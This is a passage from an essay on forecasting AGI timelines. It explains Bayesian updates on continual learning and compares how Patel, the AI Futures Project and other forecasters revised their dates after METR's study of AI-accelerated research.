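The calculation multiplies the three results as if they were independent, but successive models share training methods, data and developers. Developers may also have put no effort into the ability, perhaps because other improvements were easier to sell, and that lack of effort would explain all three failures.

Suppose present methods are enough, but there is a 20% chance that no developer tried to close the gap during the whole period. If developers did try, each generation has only a 12.5% chance of showing no gain. Each generation's overall chance of showing no gain is still 30%, as before. But a lack of effort would affect all three generations, so the chance of three in a row without a gain is 20% instead of 2.7%, and three such generations provide about as much evidence as one. The probability that a new method is necessary therefore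 rises to only 72% instead of 95%, and the forecast for a milestone that requires the ability falls to 28% instead of 17%.

Different models can improve on a test for the same reason. If developers buy practice tasks that resemble the test, every new model will score higher on it, whether or not the ability improves anywhere else. Results from a new test, or from a new developer with a different approach, are better evidence about the ability than results from another model of the same kind.

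A test on which every model scores near zero is also weak evidence. If it is so hard that a new generation of models has a 90% chance of showing no gain under one view and a 95% chance under the other, three generations without a gain raise the second view's probability only from 50% to 54%, because that result was likely under both views.

For the same reason, the fact that a weakness has persisted so far barely counts against Kokotajlo's forecast. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as inefficient learning to "melt away" once AI has automated AI research. If he is right, several generations of AI may well show no gain before the gap closes quickly. If each generation has a 70% chance of showing no gain, three such generations in a row raise the probability of the rival view, that people must find a new method to close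 the gap, from 50% to only 60%. The pace of AI research itself would be better evidence about Kokotajlo's view.

### How Patel changed his mind without changing his diagnosis

Patel based the dates he forecast in 2025 partly on analogies with earlier progress. He thought computer use was at the stage language had reached with GPT-2, and GPT-4 had come four years after GPT-2. He expected progress on computer use to be slow because a model would have to work for hours before its attempt could be scored in training, there was no large collection of recorded computer use to learn from, and even simple training ideas had taken years to get right. He saw no obvious way for models to learn on the job, but he thought seven years was a long time, since GPT-1 had appeared only seven years earlier.

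He also argued that a weakness would matter more if it lasted beyond 2030. Developers had increased the computing power used for training more than fourfold a year, and he thought limits on chips, electricity and money would end this growth by about 2030. After that, the chance of reaching AGI in any given year would fall sharply. Such a timeline has much of its probability in the next few years and a long tail after them, so the median alone leaves out much of the forecast.

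Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that earlier that year he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. His evidence included METR's study of Anthropic and rapid progress on checkable tasks.

Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still held that models' lack of basic learning abilities limits how productive they are. But he seems to have changed his mind about whether the milestone requires those abilities. If AI can match the best human AI researchers without lasting memory, it can speed up research, and the faster research can then produce that memory. Kokotajlo made a similar argument in 2025, which Patel had found very implausible.

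The change makes his forecast depend less on continual learning and more on whether AI research is mostly checkable work, which is still uncertain. It is easy to check whether an experiment was run and scored correctly, but harder to check whether it was worth running. Researchers at OpenAI still credited people with most of the central ideas behind its 2026 models.

### What the AI Futures Project measures instead

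The AI Futures Project bases its timelines on trends in what AI can do rather than on a list of what it lacks. Its model originally used METR's time horizon to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The horizon had been doubling faster than he expected. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

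By August, the group had become less satisfied with the time horizon. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and forecasters disagree strongly about whether growth will speed up. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two more measures, revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They prefer coding uplift and extrapolate the doubling of

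uplift − 1.

An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so subtracting 1 leaves only the speed that AI adds. If uplift were 1.5 and the remainder doubled every six months, uplift would reach 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after 18 months.

None of these measures directly tests for continual learning. Revenue should still reflect the weakness, because customers pay less for a system that keeps repeating mistakes. Coding uplift reflects the weakness only to the extent that it slows programmers down, so a forecast based on uplift could be right about coding but too early for other jobs.

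The group then shortened its timelines sharply because of METR's Anthropic study. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from the study that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4%. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

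The group's methods give somewhat different dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement points to July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI leads points to late 2027, and staff estimates of their own productivity point to mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 if it keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate for November. It gives a later date if those futures must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

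This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use METR's study or Anthropic's own data. If Toby Ord is right that progress has sped up by only 1.4 times, several of the dates would all move later. The group calls its analysis of why the earlier model went wrong highly preliminary.

### How other forecasters took the same news

Zvi notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. But six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5. Zvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of the large updates corrected an earlier failure to take such statements seriously. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

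He is right that METR's confirmation should have changed a forecast only a little if the forecaster already believed Anthropic. It should have mattered more to a forecaster who didn't, even though METR had to leave out much of its evidence.

Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The researcher Paul Christiano gives this a one-in-three chance if nobody slows development down, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). Both the extrapolation and his estimate depend on automating research and on progress continuing to accelerate afterwards.

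In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. The acceleration would continue only if better AI supplied enough extra research effort to produce still better AI, even without more computing power.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts this second step. He gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. For 2027, Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence, while Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. What happens by the end of 2027 will therefore be much stronger evidence about Kokotajlo's view than about Erdil's long timeline, since good game-playing AI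 could appear on either a slow or a fast timeline.

Other forecasts use different milestones. For Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, the milestone is AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *My AI Opinions*, he lists a memory bottleneck that "hackish scratchpads can't compensate for" among the reasons to expect later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more demanding milestone, AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a less demanding one, "weakly general AI".

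| Forecaster | Milestone | Central date | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | November 2026 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | June 2026 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | November 2026 |
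| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | April to May 2026 |

Much of the spread between forecasts comes from differences in the milestones they use. If a milestone covers every occupation, one lasting weakness can delay it, so the experts' 2050 forecast conflicts less with a forecast of automated AI research in 2027 than it seems to. The Metaculus, Astral Codex Ten and Forecasting Research Institute figures also predate METR's November reports, so they don't show how those forecasters would react to the reports.

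Metaculus's date for weakly general AI moved later while benchmark scores rose. That shift may have been reasonable. If a milestone requires one system to pass several different tests and only one test is holding it up, progress on the others doesn't bring the milestone closer. Forecasters may also have expected faster gains than they saw.

Naam estimates, from OpenAI's and Google's records of their own research work, that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete by more than a hundredfold. He thinks forecasters should trust such records over extrapolated benchmarks. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, however, calculate that AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of that scenario. Both claims can be true, because AI that fails at many long tasks can still save researchers a lot of time. The scenario could therefore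 be too optimistic about unsupervised work and too cautious about research directed by people.

### Weaknesses that closed and usefulness that lagged

People who say AI will never do something have often been wrong. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* reports that language models went from barely being able to multiply two numbers to winning programming competitions by early 2025. It also reports that in October 2026 AI solved hundreds of important mathematical problems, many of them open for decades.

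Sceptics also used to doubt that language models could produce new insights. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. They reportedly wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Because a person took part, the proof doesn't show what the model could do alone, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that models only repeat what they have read.

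These weaknesses were all in checkable tasks, which are the easiest to train on, so the lesson should apply less to other tasks. In the same newsletter, Zvi calls AI models "remarkably bad" at writing, even though they could write before they could do arithmetic well. A forecaster should therefore expect a weakness in a checkable task to disappear sooner than one that depends on taste or on a particular employer's habits.

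Predictions of usefulness have often been too optimistic. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, which Zvi judges "clearly wrong" for the industry as a whole. OpenAI's Greg Brockman called 2025 the year of agents, while the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spoke of a decade of agents. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi considered Brockman's claim at least premature.

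Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, told Patel in 2025 that people would be able to leave their taxes entirely to an AI by the end of 2026. Patel bet on 2028 instead. No model met the standard for an employee in Epoch's office trial in November, which suggests the researchers were too optimistic, although preparing a tax return is a narrower job.

Hanania writes in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who expected AI to improve very quickly were right, but that the growth and job losses others expected have yet to appear. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) goes further, arguing that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

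Capability and use have different causes, so this record doesn't show that AI's effects will always be slow. Alexander forecasts them separately. He puts a 25% chance on less than three years between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and a 50% chance on less than ten. A forecaster who gave both steps a single date could blame a missing ability for a delay caused by regulation or staff training.

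### How a changed definition spoils an update

The probabilities in a Bayesian update apply to a particular test. Suppose a forecaster who believes a new method is needed dismisses every gain on that test as "not real learning". The forecaster will then record "no gain" whatever the models do, so the record is equally likely whether or not a new method is needed, and it should leave the odds unchanged. If the forecaster still multiplies the odds by 2.7 for each generation, three generations of steady improvement will turn even odds into 95% confidence that no improvement is possible with present methods.

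An optimist can make the same mistake by accepting any system that stores notes as proof of continual learning. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code shows how easily the standard can shift. He now says that it came true at Anthropic and that people had read too much into it. The forecast would have been easier to judge if he had specified whose code he meant.

Changing a requirement can be reasonable if new evidence shows that the old one was wrong. When Kokotajlo cut the horizon that an automated coder needs from three years to one, he removed about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). At his estimate of four months per doubling, that alone brings the date forward by about six months if growth stays steady. Claude Opus 4.6 also contributed to the faster trend he was extrapolating. A forecaster who uses one model both to steepen the trend and to lower the requirement risks counting some of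 the same evidence twice. Publishing the date under both the old and new requirements would show how much the change affects the forecast.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) compared AI progress with a concrete expectation. He had earlier set out the case for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. The actual horizon was well short of that, but it was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the 185 days of 2024. He concluded that progress had sped up somewhat but not dramatically. Readers could check his conclusion because the expectation was a number on a public test.

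*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* does something similar for the whole path to AGI. It lists indicators that should show major progress if AGI is only a few years away, many of them in 2025 and nearly all in 2026. Models have since met one indicator, clearly superhuman scores on very hard benchmarks, and researchers now routinely use agents for tasks of several hours. But models can't yet adapt to a job as a new employee would, and no published test shows the breakthrough in continuous learning that the essay described. "Major progress" is also vague enough that optimists and sceptics could score the same list differently.

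### How to write the test down beforehand

A forecaster who cares about bookkeeping could write a more precise test. In December 2027, the best publicly available system will work through a year of accounts for each of 30 small firms. An accountant will correct each mistake once, and the score will be the share of corrected mistakes that the system repeats. A gain means that this share is at least 20 percentage points lower than for the best system of December 2026. Notes count as memory, since the firm cares only whether mistakes recur. The whole year may cost no more than $500 per firm.

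The forecaster should also say in advance how problems with the test will be handled. If developers obtain the accounts, an accountant replaces the accounts and retests both years' systems. If no system can finish the work within the price limit, the result counts as no gain, and a separate note records how the systems did without the limit. Someone with no stake in the forecast should judge unclear cases.

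Finally, the forecaster should calculate the new forecast for each possible result before seeing any results. With the invented probabilities from the worked example, a gain in the next generation would raise the chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 from 37.5% to 50%, and no gain would lower it to about 27%. At even odds between the two views, the chance of a gain is 45%, so the two forecasts average 0.45 × 50% + 0.55 × 27.3% = 37.5%, which matches the original forecast. If the average were lower, the forecaster would already be expecting bad news that the original forecast left out, and should lower that forecast now.
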